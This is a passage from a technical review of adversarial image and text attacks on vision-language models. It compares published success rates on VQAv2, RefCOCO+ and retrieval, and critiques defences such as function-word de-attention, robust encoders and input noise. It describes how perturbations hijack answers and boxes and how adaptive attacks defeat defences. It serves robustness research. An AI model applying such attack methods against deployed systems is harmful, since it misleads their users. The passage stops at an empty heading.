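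### Transfer results from 2025 and 2026

The 2023 and 2024 results of VLATTACK, VQAttack, and Guan and colleagues are now out of date. They concern fairly small models fine-tuned for one task, and attack methods have improved since.

In 2025, Ramesh Babu and colleagues fooled ViLT on 94.3% of VQAv2 questions, BLIP on 91.0% and GIT on 80.43%, using attacks transferred from a substitute model. They first trained the substitute to give an image and its question a representation close to that of the correct answer, then changed pixels and words to push the two representations apart. The training brings the substitute closer to question answering than an ordinary pre-trained model is, which may be why the attack transfers so well.

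The substitute's design closely resembles ViLT's, so ViLT isn't an unfamiliar victim. BLIP resembles the substitute less, which makes the 91.0% more striking. VLATTACK reached only 48.78%, even though it used BLIP's own pre-trained version.

The text limits leave room for doubt, however. Ramesh Babu and colleagues choose the altered question by minimising

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathcal{L}+\lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho$$

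where 𝓛 is the similarity between the two representations, NLL is high for unnatural text, ρ is high when the meaning has changed, and each λ sets the weight of a penalty. These penalties discourage a change of meaning but don't forbid it. If turning "red" into "blue" lowers 𝓛 enough, the attack will accept the cost. The paper gives no separate rates for image and text and no human check of the questions, so the share of spurious successes could be small or large.

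*The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) reports transfer results on COCO photographs, but for retrieval (matching images with captions) rather than for VQAv2. With a budget of 8/255, Co-Attack computed on ALBEF prevents TCL from ranking a correct caption first in 57.33% of cases, and the best attack in the comparison does so in 97.54%. From ALBEF to a version of CLIP, which has a quite different design, the rates are 50.71% for Co-Attack and 79.28% for the best attack. Retrieval may be easier to disrupt than question answering, because it depends directly on the representations that these attacks disturb. Still, a current attack would probably exceed the 61.32% that VQAttack achieved on question answering from ALBEF to TCL with twice the budget.

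## People and objects in RefCOCO+

RefCOCO+ has one test set for people (testA) and one for everything else (testB), including animals, so the giraffes in the earlier examples count as objects. Models find people more reliably than objects. Without an attack, MiniGPT-v2 returns the right box for 82.57% of the phrases about people and 70.30% of those about objects, and ALBEF does so for 65.90% and 46.30%. It is less clear whether models are also easier to fool about objects, because the answer changes with the measure, the victim model and the model used to compute the perturbation.

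### Accuracy lost to untargeted attacks

The attack on the image representation by Gao and colleagues cut MiniGPT-v2's accuracy by 54.8 percentage points on people, to 27.78%, and by 57.7 points on objects, to 12.64%. These losses are close in percentage points, but relative to clean accuracy the loss was much larger on objects (82%) than on people (66%). The number of correct boxes fell from about 4,730 to 1,590 for people, and from about 3,440 to 620 for objects.

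The drop in percentage points is the number of extra mistakes to expect per hundred phrases, and it hardly differs between the two subsets. The gap of 2.9 points is about the size of the sampling error, which is ±1.9 points, or ±2.7 if phrases about the same object tend to fail together. The drop as a share of the original accuracy is a better guide to how fragile a correct box is, and by that measure objects look clearly easier to fool. Accidental corrections don't explain the difference in shares. If the attack had corrected 10% of the initially wrong boxes in each subset, the attack success rates would be 68% for people and 86% for objects, which is slightly further apart.

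Other models give different results. In *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) attacked an ordinary fine-tuned ALBEF as the baseline for a defence, using PGD and an attack from the AutoAttack collection that they label APGD. *VEAttack* reports three attacks on ReCLIP, which finds objects with CLIP's image encoder and was not trained on referring expressions. The losses below are calculated from the published accuracies.

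| Victim, attack and budget | People, before and after | Objects, before and after | Points lost, people / objects | Share lost, people / objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2, image representation, 16/255 | 82.57 → 27.78 | 70.30 → 12.64 | 54.8 / 57.7 | 66% / 82% |
| MiniGPT-v2, correct text, 16/255 | 82.57 → 42.42 | 70.30 → 28.65 | 40.2 / 41.7 | 49% / 59% |
| ALBEF, PGD, 2/255 | 65.9 → 48.5 | 46.3 → 33.1 | 17.4 / 13.2 | 26% / 29% |
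| ALBEF, APGD, 2/255 | 65.9 → 50.0 | 46.3 → 38.9 | 15.9 / 7.4 | 24% / 16% |
| ALBEF, PGD, 4/255 | 65.9 → 44.5 | 46.3 → 31.4 | 21.4 / 14.9 | 32% / 32% |
| ALBEF, APGD, 4/255 | 65.9 → 47.2 | 46.3 → 37.7 | 18.7 / 8.6 | 28% / 19% |
| ReCLIP, VEAttack, 2/255 | 50.8 → 24.6 | 49.1 → 29.6 | 26.2 / 19.5 | 52% / 40% |
| ReCLIP, VT-Attack, 2/255 | 50.8 → 34.7 | 49.1 → 37.9 | 16.1 / 11.2 | 32% / 23% |
| ReCLIP, AttackVLM-ii, 2/255 | 50.8 → 28.5 | 49.1 → 27.9 | 22.3 / 21.2 | 44% / 43% |

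On ALBEF, scores for people drop by more points than scores for objects in every row. In relative terms, the drops under PGD are about equal, but those under APGD are larger for people. The paper's main table doesn't show this difference because it averages the two subsets.

The APGD rows are weak evidence that ALBEF is easier to fool about people than about objects. PGD lowered accuracy on objects by nearly twice as many points as APGD did, so APGD was far from the worst case on objects. Attacks can also accidentally correct a wrong box, which matters more on ALBEF because it starts with the wrong box for over half of the object phrases. At 2/255, APGD's attack success rates on people and objects would be equal if it had corrected 13% of the initially wrong boxes in each subset.

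ReCLIP is a better counterexample to the MiniGPT-v2 result. Its accuracy falls more on people than on objects under all three attacks, though the difference is large for VEAttack and VT-Attack and negligible for AttackVLM-ii. Because its clean accuracy is almost the same on people and objects, this holds whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of clean accuracy.

### Swapped boxes and base rates

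For targeted attacks, whether object or people phrases appear more vulnerable can depend on whether the comparison accounts for the base rate. The swapped-box attack made MiniGPT-v2 return the attacker's box for 33.22% of object phrases and 30.66% of people phrases. Without any attack, the model returned that box for 14.1% of object phrases and 7.87% of people phrases. Subtracting these base rates leaves a gain of 19.1 points on objects and 22.8 on people, which makes people phrases appear more vulnerable.

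Most of the difference in base rates seems to come from ordinary mistakes. MiniGPT-v2 is wrong more often about objects than about people, but it picks the attacker's box in a similar share of its mistakes, 47% for objects and 45% for people. These shares assume that the attacker's box is never the correct one. The model's lower clean accuracy on objects therefore inflates the attacker's raw success rate on them.

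Subtraction understates the gain if some of the earlier hits don't survive the attack. If only a share k of them do, the share of phrases that hit the target only because of the attack is the following, with h as the hit rate and b as the base rate:

$$h-kb$$

That is (30.66 − 7.87k)% for people and (33.22 − 14.1k)% for objects. The two are equal when k is 0.41, so the reversal holds if more than 41% of the earlier hits survive. This seems likely because the attack pushes the model towards the box it already returned.

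Tian and colleagues ran a similar attack on ALBEF. Their target was another object in the photograph, or the top left corner if the photograph had only one object. They also counted a hit when the IoU between the model's box and the target was above 0.5. ALBEF can easily hit another object by mistake, because it ranks ready-made boxes, many of which surround other objects.

| Victim, attack and budget | People, before and after | Objects, before and after | Gain, people / objects |
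|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2, PGD, 16/255 | 7.87 → 30.66 | 14.1 → 33.22 | 22.8 / 19.1 |
| ALBEF, PGD, 2/255 | 10.40 → 16.40 | 20.93 → 25.73 | 6.0 / 4.8 |
| ALBEF, APGD, 2/255 | 10.40 → 20.40 | 20.93 → 26.53 | 10.0 / 5.6 |
| ALBEF, PGD, 4/255 | 10.40 → 17.47 | 20.93 → 24.40 | 7.1 / 3.5 |
| ALBEF, APGD, 4/255 | 10.40 → 20.40 | 20.93 → 26.53 | 10.0 / 5.6 |

Every row shows the same reversal, with more hits on objects but a larger gain on people. The main results in the paper show only that success is higher on people, 6.70% against 6.07% for PGD at 2/255. These figures match the gain divided by the share of phrases that were not already hitting the target:

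$$\frac{h-b}{1-b}$$

For people, this is 6.00/(100 − 10.40), or 6.70%. On MiniGPT-v2, the same formula gives 24.7% for people and 22.3% for objects.

The ALBEF reversal is less certain than the one on MiniGPT-v2. The rates in these rows are multiples of 1/750, which suggests that Tian and colleagues tested 750 phrases per subset. At that sample size, the 1.2-point gap between the gains under PGD at 2/255 could easily be chance. The 4.4-point gap under APGD is larger than the sampling error, which is at least ±2.7 points. People also come out ahead under PGD at 2/255 only if 89% of the earlier hits survive, compared with 58% under APGD.

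PGD's search may have been poor. Any change that fits within 2/255 also fits within 4/255, yet for objects, PGD hit the target less often at 4/255.

The attack with a fixed box in the top left corner avoids most of these problems because its base rates are close to zero. It succeeded on 62.90% of people phrases and 61.11% of object phrases. An attacker with full access to MiniGPT-v2 can therefore make it return a box of the attacker's choice about equally often in both subsets, even though the model's correct boxes are easier to disrupt for objects than for people.

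### Results under transfer

Four papers on transfer attacks give ALBEF's accuracy on the validation set, testA and testB. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) computes perturbations on a version of ALBEF trained for retrieval and tests them on one fine-tuned for grounding. Its attack, SGA, compares each image at several sizes with several matching captions, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on a single image-caption pair. *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of models, and its attack also pushes images towards captions that don't match them. Both papers limit the image perturbation to 2/255 and the text change to one word.

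| Attack | Validation | People | Objects | Points lost, people / objects | Share lost, people / objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.46 | 65.89 | 46.25 | | |
| Co-Attack | 54.26 | 61.80 | 43.81 | 4.1 / 2.4 | 6.2% / 5.3% |
| SGA | 53.55 | 61.19 | 43.71 | 4.7 / 2.5 | 7.1% / 5.5% |
| DRA | 53.88 | 61.18 | 43.38 | 4.7 / 2.9 | 7.1% / 6.2% |
| HQA-VLAttack | 46.48 | 54.31 | 36.90 | 11.6 / 9.4 | 17.6% / 20.2% |

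The two papers report identical figures for Co-Attack and SGA, so these are probably one set of results and not a replication. The three weaker attacks lower accuracy more on people than on objects, both in points and as a share of the original accuracy. HQA-VLAttack lowers accuracy by more points on people but by a larger share on objects, although the 2.6-point gap in shares is within the sampling error if phrases about the same object fail together. *OT-Attack* (2023) reports accuracies of 63.5% on people and 45.0% on objects after its attack on ALBEF. If the model started from the usual accuracies, it lost 2.4 points on people and 1.3 on objects, in line with the other weak attacks.

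The fourth paper, *MAA* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2025), has the most useful comparison because it keeps the victim model fixed and changes only the model used to compute the attack. Its method enlarges each image and slides a window across it so that the attack also disturbs fine local detail. The perturbation budget was 4/255 for the image and one changed word for the text. Before the attack, the grounding version of ALBEF scored 51.24% on the validation set, 56.71% on people and 44.79% on objects. The table shows how many percentage points it lost.

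| Attack | From CLIP: validation | From CLIP: people | From CLIP: objects | From ALBEF: validation | From ALBEF: people | From ALBEF: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (image only) | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 1.32 | 0.44 | 3.90 |
| BERT-Attack (text only) | 8.16 | 8.40 | 7.56 | 5.24 | 4.68 | 8.95 |
| Co-Attack | 8.12 | 8.98 | 7.28 | 8.02 | 8.91 | 9.71 |
| SGA | 6.20 | 6.85 | 6.01 | 6.30 | 6.90 | 8.18 |
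| ETU (image only) | 1.08 | 1.59 | 1.18 | 2.92 | 4.07 | 4.78 |
| VLATTACK | 4.72 | 6.06 | 5.29 | 8.86 | 9.23 | 9.27 |
| VLPTransferAttack | 6.55 | 6.99 | 6.30 | 8.48 | 8.62 | 9.34 |
| MAA | 10.15 | 11.16 | 9.02 | 9.89 | 10.01 | 11.39 |

All eight attacks lower accuracy by more points on people than on objects when computed on CLIP, and by more points on objects when computed on ALBEF, though some of the differences are tiny. Relative to clean accuracy, MAA lowers accuracy by about 20% on each subset when computed on CLIP, and by 18% on people and 25% on objects when computed on ALBEF. The relative vulnerability of people and objects therefore depends on the model used to compute the attack as well as on the victim.

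The results also conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, who likewise crafted their attacks on ALBEF and tested them on ALBEF. SGA reduced accuracy more on people than on objects in their experiment, but more on objects than on people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The experiments used different budgets and different victim models. Before the attack, the ALBEF in the MAA paper scores 9 points lower on people but only 1.5 points lower on objects. The published figures don't show which of these differences matters.

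### Possible causes

Average difficulty can't explain the whole gap between objects and people in the MiniGPT-v2 results. The simplest explanation would be that phrases about objects are harder, so the model is less confident in its correct boxes and an attack changes them more easily. But in Gao and colleagues' results, MiniGPT-v2's clean accuracy is 82.15% on the RefCOCO objects and 82.57% on the RefCOCO+ people, so the two sets are about equally hard for it. The attack on the image representation still removed 77% of its accuracy on the objects and 66% on the people. This comparison is rough, because two sets with the same average difficulty may contain different mixes of easy and hard phrases.

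Unlike RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ bans location words. The attack removed 60% of the accuracy on people and 77% on objects in RefCOCO, compared with 66% and 82% in RefCOCO+. Losses were larger in RefCOCO+ for both subsets, but the gap between people and objects stayed at about 16 points.

Other differences in wording remain untested. People might often describe a person by clothing and an object by its category or colour, and a one-word edit might harm one kind of phrase more than the other. The BERT-Attack results in the MAA paper only partly fit this idea, because the order of the subsets depends on the model used to choose the words. Nobody checked whether the edited phrases still described the right target equally often in both subsets.

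Object size is a plausible cause, but none of these papers tests it directly or reports success rates by object size. If the objects in testB are smaller on average than the people in testA, shifting the predicted boxes by the same number of pixels will make more of them wrong in testB. Size could also affect ALBEF, which picks from ready-made boxes. Its encoder divides a 384-by-384 image into 576 patches, and an object that spans a tenth of the image in each direction covers only about six of them, so an attack would need to disturb only a few patches to hide it.

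Models could be easier to fool on phrases about people if people tend to have more similar objects nearby. A phrase about one player in a team photograph has many plausible wrong answers, while a phrase about one of two buses has only one. The average of 3.9 similar objects per image pools people and objects, so it doesn't show whether the two differ. Crowding could explain why ReCLIP loses more accuracy on people, but this is a conjecture. Crowding can also hide successful attacks, as with the two overlapping giraffes.

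The effects of training frequency and category variety are hard to separate. "Person" is one of COCO's 80 categories, but if the validation phrases mix the kinds in testA and testB, the accuracies of MiniGPT-v2 and ALBEF imply that between 48% and 62% of the validation phrases describe people. If the training phrases have a similar mix, a model sees about as many examples of people as of all the other categories combined.

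ReCLIP lacks this training, and its advantage on people over objects nearly disappears in clean accuracy and reverses under attack. This is indirect evidence that the training matters, but ReCLIP also differs from MiniGPT-v2 and ALBEF in its design and other training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

### A matched comparison

A fairer experiment would compare a person and an object in the same photograph, such as a rider and one of several horses. Gao and colleagues' attack on the image representation suits this design because it ignores the phrase, so a single perturbed image can test both targets. The experiment could run as follows:

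1. Choose pairs whose boxes are similar in size and have a similar number of neighbours of the same category.
2. Write phrases of the same length and kind for both, such as one category word and one colour, and have people check that each phrase fits only its target.
3. Keep the pairs for which the model finds both targets before the attack, and match them on how confident it was.
4. Perturb each photograph once and count how often only the person's box becomes wrong and how often only the object's does.

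If about 30% of pairs gave different results for the person and the object, a study would need about 940 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points. Finding enough suitable photographs could be difficult, because testA and testB separate people from objects. The training images offer more choice, but researchers would have to exclude the chosen photographs from the model's training.

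If the gap between people and objects disappeared in these pairs, one or more of the matched properties would be responsible, and researchers could drop one matching condition at a time to find out which. Matching only on size would show how much of the gap is due to size. Researchers could also change the target's size directly by cropping the photograph around it and enlarging the result, as long as every neighbour stayed in view.

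Testing the effect of training frequency requires a separate experiment, because changing the test photographs doesn't change what a model has learned. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of the same model on the same number of phrases, one with the usual share of people and one with people cut to the share of an ordinary category such as horses. If frequency explains why boxes for people are more robust, the second copy should lose more of its correct boxes for people under the same attack. To test the effect of object variety, researchers could train a third copy with the usual share of people but only a few object categories, each with many examples.

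## What a low success rate shows about a model

A successful attack proves that the model can fail on that input, but an unsuccessful search may have missed a perturbation that works. The success rate is therefore a lower limit on the model's vulnerability, and a low rate can come from a robust model or a weak attack. This matters most when evaluating defences, because a weak attack makes even an ineffective defence look good.

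### Four checks on an attack

Much of the advice on testing defences goes back to a 2019 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) summarises the mistakes it warns about. One is to run an attack with poor settings, such as too few steps. Another is to overlook gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless for finding harmful perturbations that still exist. Four checks help catch these mistakes.

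A larger budget should not lower an attack's success rate, because the attacker could reuse any perturbation found with a smaller one. If the success rate on the same inputs drops, the search has missed perturbations that it found with the smaller budget.

When the attacker computes the perturbation on the victim model itself, more steps, more random starts or a better search method should not lower the success rate. An attack that uses the victim's weights should also succeed more often than one computed on another model. If it doesn't, the victim's gradient may be masked.

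An attack with an unlimited budget (255/255) can replace the whole photograph, so it should almost always succeed against a model that uses the image. If the success rate levels off well below 100% as the budget grows, the search is poor or something in the test makes success impossible for some inputs.

Finally, the attack should be adaptive, meaning that its designer knows the defence and tries to get around it. A low success rate is weak evidence that the model is robust if the attack fails these four checks, and even an attack that passes them all can miss the worst perturbations.

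### How function-word de-attention works

Tian and colleagues designed a defence called function-word de-attention. Function words, such as "the" and "of", give a sentence its structure but describe little in the image. In an experiment on retrieval, removing them from the text made attacks less successful, whereas removing verbs or adjectives didn't. Tian and colleagues suggest that function words mean so little that an attacker can easily link them to the wrong part of an image.

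ALBEF combines text and image through cross-attention. For each word, it scores every image patch, turns the scores into weights, and mixes information from the patches in those proportions. In "giraffe with lowered head", even "with" gets its own mixture of patches, although nothing in the photograph looks like "with". The defence subtracts this contribution as follows:

1. The text encoder processes the phrase twice, once in full and once with every ordinary word except the function words hidden.
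2. The model computes the usual cross-attention output, A, from the full phrase. It also scores the image patches against the function words alone.
3. It turns those scores into weights in two ways. One shows which patches each function word favours, and the other shows which function word each patch responds to most. This produces two estimates of the distraction, Ãₜ and Ãᵥ.
4. It subtracts each estimate from A and keeps the smaller result at each position.

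In symbols, the new output is

$$\hat{A}=\min\left(A-\mathcal{G}(\tilde{A}_t),\;A-\mathcal{G}(\tilde{A}_v)\right)$$

where 𝒢 controls how much the model subtracts. For the main RefCOCO+ results, Tian and colleagues apply the subtraction in the first two layers that combine text and image, and in half of the parallel attention calculations in each layer. They then fine-tune ALBEF as usual. They add no parameters and train on no perturbed images, so the defence costs much less than adversarial training, which generates new attacks throughout training.

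Most of the 91 entries in the word list are words like "the" and "is", but the list also includes "under", "no" and "more", which can change what a phrase describes or how a question should be answered. RefCOCO+ bans location words, so it is a fairly easy test for a model that attends less to "under". VQAv2 would be a harder test, but Tian and colleagues tested only retrieval and grounding.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the choice of words. On retrieval, completely hiding the function words cut attack success by only 1.6%, while subtracting their attention cut it by 23%. Subtracting attention for "a", "an" and "the" alone, or for adjectives, cut it by 9% to 15%. Adjectives carry a lot of meaning, so their result suggests the subtraction itself accounts for part of the effect.

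### The 93% reduction on RefCOCO+

The main test on RefCOCO+ is the targeted attack on ALBEF from the comparison of people and objects. The attack aims at another object or the top left corner. The rates below are for a budget of 2/255 and are corrected for the base rate. Tian and colleagues designed Masked APGD, a version of APGD that hides the function words, to get around their own defence.

| Attack | People, undefended | People, defended | Relative fall | Objects, undefended | Objects, defended | Relative fall |
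|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.70% | 1.36% | 80% | 6.07% | 0.00% | 100% |
| APGD | 11.16% | 2.41% | 78% | 7.08% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Masked APGD | 11.16% | 1.80% | 84% | 7.42% | 0.00% | 100% |

The six relative falls average 90.3%, but the paper reports 93.16%. The difference comes from the object success rates that the main table prints as 0.00. On objects, the defended model returned the attacker's box slightly less often after the attack than before it, so the corrected rates were slightly below zero. Using these negative values gives falls of 103% to 109% and reproduces the published average. A defence can't remove more than all of an attack's success, so 90% is the better figure. Counting the negative rates as zero also lowers the average at 4/255, from 91.50% to 89.4%.

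A relative fall also hides how rarely the attacks succeeded without the defence. Averaged over the six cases, the defence lowered targeted success by about 7 percentage points, from 8.3% to 0.9%. With 750 phrases per subset, the attacks on the undefended model gained 45 to 75 hits on people and 36 to 48 on objects. On the defended model, they gained 9 to 16 on people and none on objects.

Clean accuracy barely changed, rising from 65.9% to 66.8% on people and falling from 46.3% to 46.1% on objects. For comparison, Tian and colleagues tried two kinds of adversarial training. TeCoA trains the image encoder to match perturbed images with the right text, and FARE trains it to keep the representation of a perturbed image close to that of the original. These lowered targeted success by only 21% and 12% at 2/255. But Tian and colleagues trained both with a budget of 1/255, to keep clean accuracy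 similar, and attacked them with budgets two to four times as large. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what adversarial training can do when its users accept a larger loss of clean accuracy.

Against untargeted attacks, the new defence appears only in combination with adversarial training, and there it adds little. These figures are the share of clean accuracy lost, averaged over three attacks, two budgets, and the people and object subsets:

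| Defence | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| TeCoA | 12.9% |
| TeCoA with function-word de-attention | 12.7% |
| FARE | 14.0% |
| FARE with function-word de-attention | 13.1% |

Adversarial training alone nearly halves the loss, and adding function-word de-attention reduces it by another 0.2 to 0.9 points. De-attention might do more on an otherwise undefended model, where there is more damage to prevent. But a defence that stops nearly all targeted attacks should normally do more than this against untargeted ones.

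### Warning signs in the undefended model

The attacks on ALBEF fail the first two checks even without a defence. When the budget doubles from 2/255 to 4/255, PGD's targeted success on objects falls from 6.07% to 4.39%. In raw counts, PGD succeeds 193 times out of 750 at the smaller budget and 183 times at the larger one. The base rate is the same in both tests, which suggests that the phrases were too, so sampling error can't explain the drop. PGD missed at least ten perturbations at 4/255 that it had found at 2/255.

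According to the paper's full results, APGD got the same number of hits at both budgets. (The main table conflicts with this, showing a small rise on objects from 7.08% to 8.06%.) Doubling how much each pixel can change should make an undefended model much easier to attack. The flat result suggests that the search got stuck or that many of the targets were impossible to hit.

Some targets may be impossible to reach. If none of ALBEF's ready-made boxes overlaps the top left corner enough, no perturbation can make the model return it. An attack with an unlimited budget would show how many targets are reachable. A success rate of 11% would be high if only 15% of targets were reachable, but very low if nearly all were.

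The untargeted results fail the second check. APGD adjusts its own step size and is supposed to improve on PGD, but it did less damage than PGD on both people and objects, at both budgets. PGD may also have fallen well short of the worst case.

The retrieval results show how much a weak attack can understate a model's vulnerability. In this task, a targeted attack tries to make an image match a caption of the attacker's choice. When undefended ALBEF was retrieving images, PGD at 2/255 succeeded 3.4% of the time, APGD 14.7%, and masked APGD 65.9%. Someone who ran only PGD could have concluded that ALBEF was almost immune. On RefCOCO+, masking the words made almost no difference, so the paper's results don't show how well a strong attack would work there.

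### The adaptive test

The defence subtracts attention for function words. All the attacks on the defended model use its full weights, so the gradients pass through this subtraction. Masked APGD also hides the function words, which leaves the defence little to subtract.

The results on retrieval suggest that this adaptation works. These are the success rates at 4/255, again with images as the search results:

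| Model | APGD, undefended | APGD, defended | Masked APGD, undefended | Masked APGD, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 16.1% | 13.7% | 80.9% | 75.8% |
| TCL | 81.1% | 58.6% | 81.6% | 86.2% |
| BLIP | 86.4% | 28.4% | 71.3% | 60.6% |

The best evidence for the defence comes from BLIP, where APGD is strong on the undefended model and much weaker on the defended one. But masked APGD regains much of the lost success rate. A fair comparison uses the best attack on each version of the model, which gives success rates of 86.4% without the defence and 60.6% with it. This is a relative fall of 30%, less than half of APGD's 67%. The same comparison shows a 6% relative fall on ALBEF and a rise of about 5 points on TCL.

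On RefCOCO+, masked APGD is less convincing as an adaptive attack. At 2/255 it hit 1.80% of people on the defended model, while ordinary APGD hit 2.41%. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary attack instead, so an adaptive attack should never do worse than the ordinary one.

Researchers could test the defense better by first finding an attack that usually succeeds on undefended ALBEF, with a larger budget if necessary, and then using it on the defended model. The attack could directly target the heat map that ALBEF uses to rank boxes. Researchers could also compute perturbations on undefended ALBEF and apply them to the defended model. If these worked better than perturbations computed on the defended model itself, that would suggest gradient masking. Gradient masking is plausible here because the subtraction involves taking the smaller of two values, which lets the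 gradient through only one of them at each position.

Tian and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test larger models and that they used the defence only on models that, like ALBEF, combine text and image in a separate set of layers. They have not applied it to LLaVA or the Qwen models, which feed image features straight into a language model. They add that a longer or shorter word list might work better. On the published evidence, the defence makes these particular attacks fail on RefCOCO+, but it is unknown how much more robust it makes ALBEF.

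### LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision on VQAv2

The tests of newer models on VQAv2 have similar problems. Fox and colleagues attacked the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 validation questions. They used untargeted white-box PGD, with 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest.

| Budget | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy | Llama 3.2 Vision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
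| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Llama's largest loss at any budget was 10.4 points, at 4/255, where it scored 32.4%. LLaVA lost up to 36 points, so Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama is more robust. They suggest that Llama's design and much larger training set may be responsible.

The baselines make that conclusion doubtful. Meta reports 75.2% accuracy for Llama on the full dataset, far above the 42.8% that Fox and colleagues measured. They think they may have formatted the prompts or images incorrectly, but argue that the change in accuracy is still informative. However, 42.8% is about what Goyal and colleagues' older model scored on VQAv2 without seeing any image. If Llama was answering mostly from the question, attacking the image would have had little effect on its accuracy.

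The scoring is also more lenient than the official VQA score. An answer counts as correct if it matches any one of the human answers, or if either contains the other. "Light" matches "streetlight", which is reasonable, but "no" also matches "snow". This lenient scoring probably helps explain LLaVA's very high score of 87.4%, and it counts some wrong answers given under attack as correct.

Llama's results fail the first check because its accuracy rises from 32.4% at a perturbation budget of 4/255 to 37.4% at 128/255. The five-point rise could be due to chance if the two runs used different questions, but a budget 32 times as large should have made accuracy collapse.

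LLaVA's results fail the unlimited-budget check. At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can use any picture, yet LLaVA still scores 51.4%. For roughly 70% of its questions, VQAv2 contains a similar photograph with a different answer, which the attacker could swap in. If LLaVA answered questions about the swapped photographs as accurately as the originals, it would score below 40% against the original answers. PGD could produce any image, but it lowered accuracy less than this swap probably would.

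One possible reason is that the loss in the paper's PGD formula depends on the image and the question but not the correct answer. If the code does the same, the search may have increased a loss that has little to do with the answer.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked the smaller, seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, their standard attack cut its VQAv2 accuracy from 75.46% to 26.34%, and a stronger one cut it to zero. Fox and colleagues' attack left the larger version at 79.0% with the same budget. The difference in model size is very unlikely to explain that gap.

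### Robust image encoders

Malik and colleagues wanted to know whether a better image encoder makes LLaVA more robust. LLaVA's standard encoder is CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. Earlier defences, such as FARE and Sim-CLIP, fine-tune CLIP on perturbed images but keep its representations close to the originals, so that the new encoder works with an existing language model. Malik and colleagues argue that this restriction limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead trained LLaVA to work with encoders that had been trained on perturbed images from the start.

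They used two attacks on 500 images from each dataset. The first is APGD with 100 steps, which pushes the model away from a single correct answer. The second, which they call APGD-Ensemble, starts with several correct answers in turn and sets aside the questions that the model already gets wrong. It then attacks the rest again with more exact arithmetic. These are the accuracies on VQAv2:

| Image encoder | No attack | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 |
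|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.46% | 28.40% | 26.34% | 0% |
| FARE | 67.10% | 40.94% | 35.72% | 19.12% |
| Sim-CLIP | 65.08% | 40.70% | 36.14% | 21.76% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on perturbed ImageNet images | 57.90% | 38.56% | 25.66% | 13.18% |
| AdvXL-H | 65.78% | 51.24% | 35.30% | 30.32% |

With CLIP, APGD leaves about 26% of LLaVA's answers correct, and doubling its budget lowers accuracy by only 2 points. The stronger attack changes all of these remaining answers without a larger budget, so their survival under APGD doesn't show that they are robust. Synonyms that still earn credit probably explain part of the difference between the attacks. In the F3 results, Zhang and colleagues left each of their models with at least 13 points, but an attack that works through several accepted answers can bring a score down to zero.

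The weaker attack can also mislead readers about which encoders are robust. Under APGD at 8/255, FARE, Sim-CLIP and AdvXL-H are within a point of one another. Under the stronger attack, AdvXL-H leads by more than 8 points, which is larger than the sampling error. Ordinary CLIP even scores slightly above the ViT-B/16 encoder under APGD, although CLIP has no defence and falls to zero under the stronger attack.

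AdvXL-H was trained first on a very large set of perturbed web images with captions, then on perturbed images from ImageNet, a classification dataset. Malik and colleagues attribute its advantage mainly to the captions, because the ViT-B/16 encoder, which was trained on ImageNet alone, did poorly. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the captions, since ViT-B/16 is also smaller and was trained on far less data.

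Their results rule out size as the whole explanation. A related encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as CLIP and was trained without the ImageNet stage. It averages 25.9% under the stronger attack across four question-answering datasets, including VQAv2, compared with 14.2% for FARE and 21.3% for the larger AdvXL-H.

Training the rest of LLaVA on perturbed images raises that 25.9% to 30.2% and lowers clean accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. With ordinary CLIP, the same training lowers clean accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the stronger attack stays at zero. The language model apparently can't learn to correct for an encoder that the attacker can control easily.

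These levels of robustness are still modest. AdvXL-H loses more than half of its VQAv2 accuracy at 8/255, and a better attack could lower it further. But the evidence of robustness is much stronger than for function-word de-attention, because the same attack reduces the undefended model's accuracy to zero.

### Noise and prompts as defences

Malik and colleagues also tried two defences that need no training. One adds random noise to the image before it reaches the model. An attack depends on a fairly precise pattern, which the noise can disrupt while leaving the photograph recognisable. With noise, LLaVA's accuracy under the stronger attack rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models.

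An attacker who knows about the noise can average the loss over many noisy copies of the image and look for a perturbation that works on most of them. Malik and colleagues ran this adaptive attack, and the noise still helped considerably. But they say the noise doesn't help against an attacker who fully knows the model and the defence, so they recommend it only against attackers who know less.

The F3 defence also adds noise, but uses noise designed to move the model's attention back towards what it would be on the clean image. In an early experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the clean image as a guide and raised InstructBLIP's score under attack from 24.88 to 45.89. A real defender doesn't have the clean image, so F3 estimates the right attention from a noisy copy of the input. The attack in that experiment also wasn't adapted to the defence, so the 21-point gain shows that the idea can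 work, but not how well it works against an adaptive attack.

The other easy defence is to change the prompt, for instance by warning the model that someone may have altered the image. An earlier study that used the single APGD attack found that such changes help. When Malik and colleagues repeated the test with the stronger attack, the benefit for ordinary LLaVA almost disappeared.

### Current models

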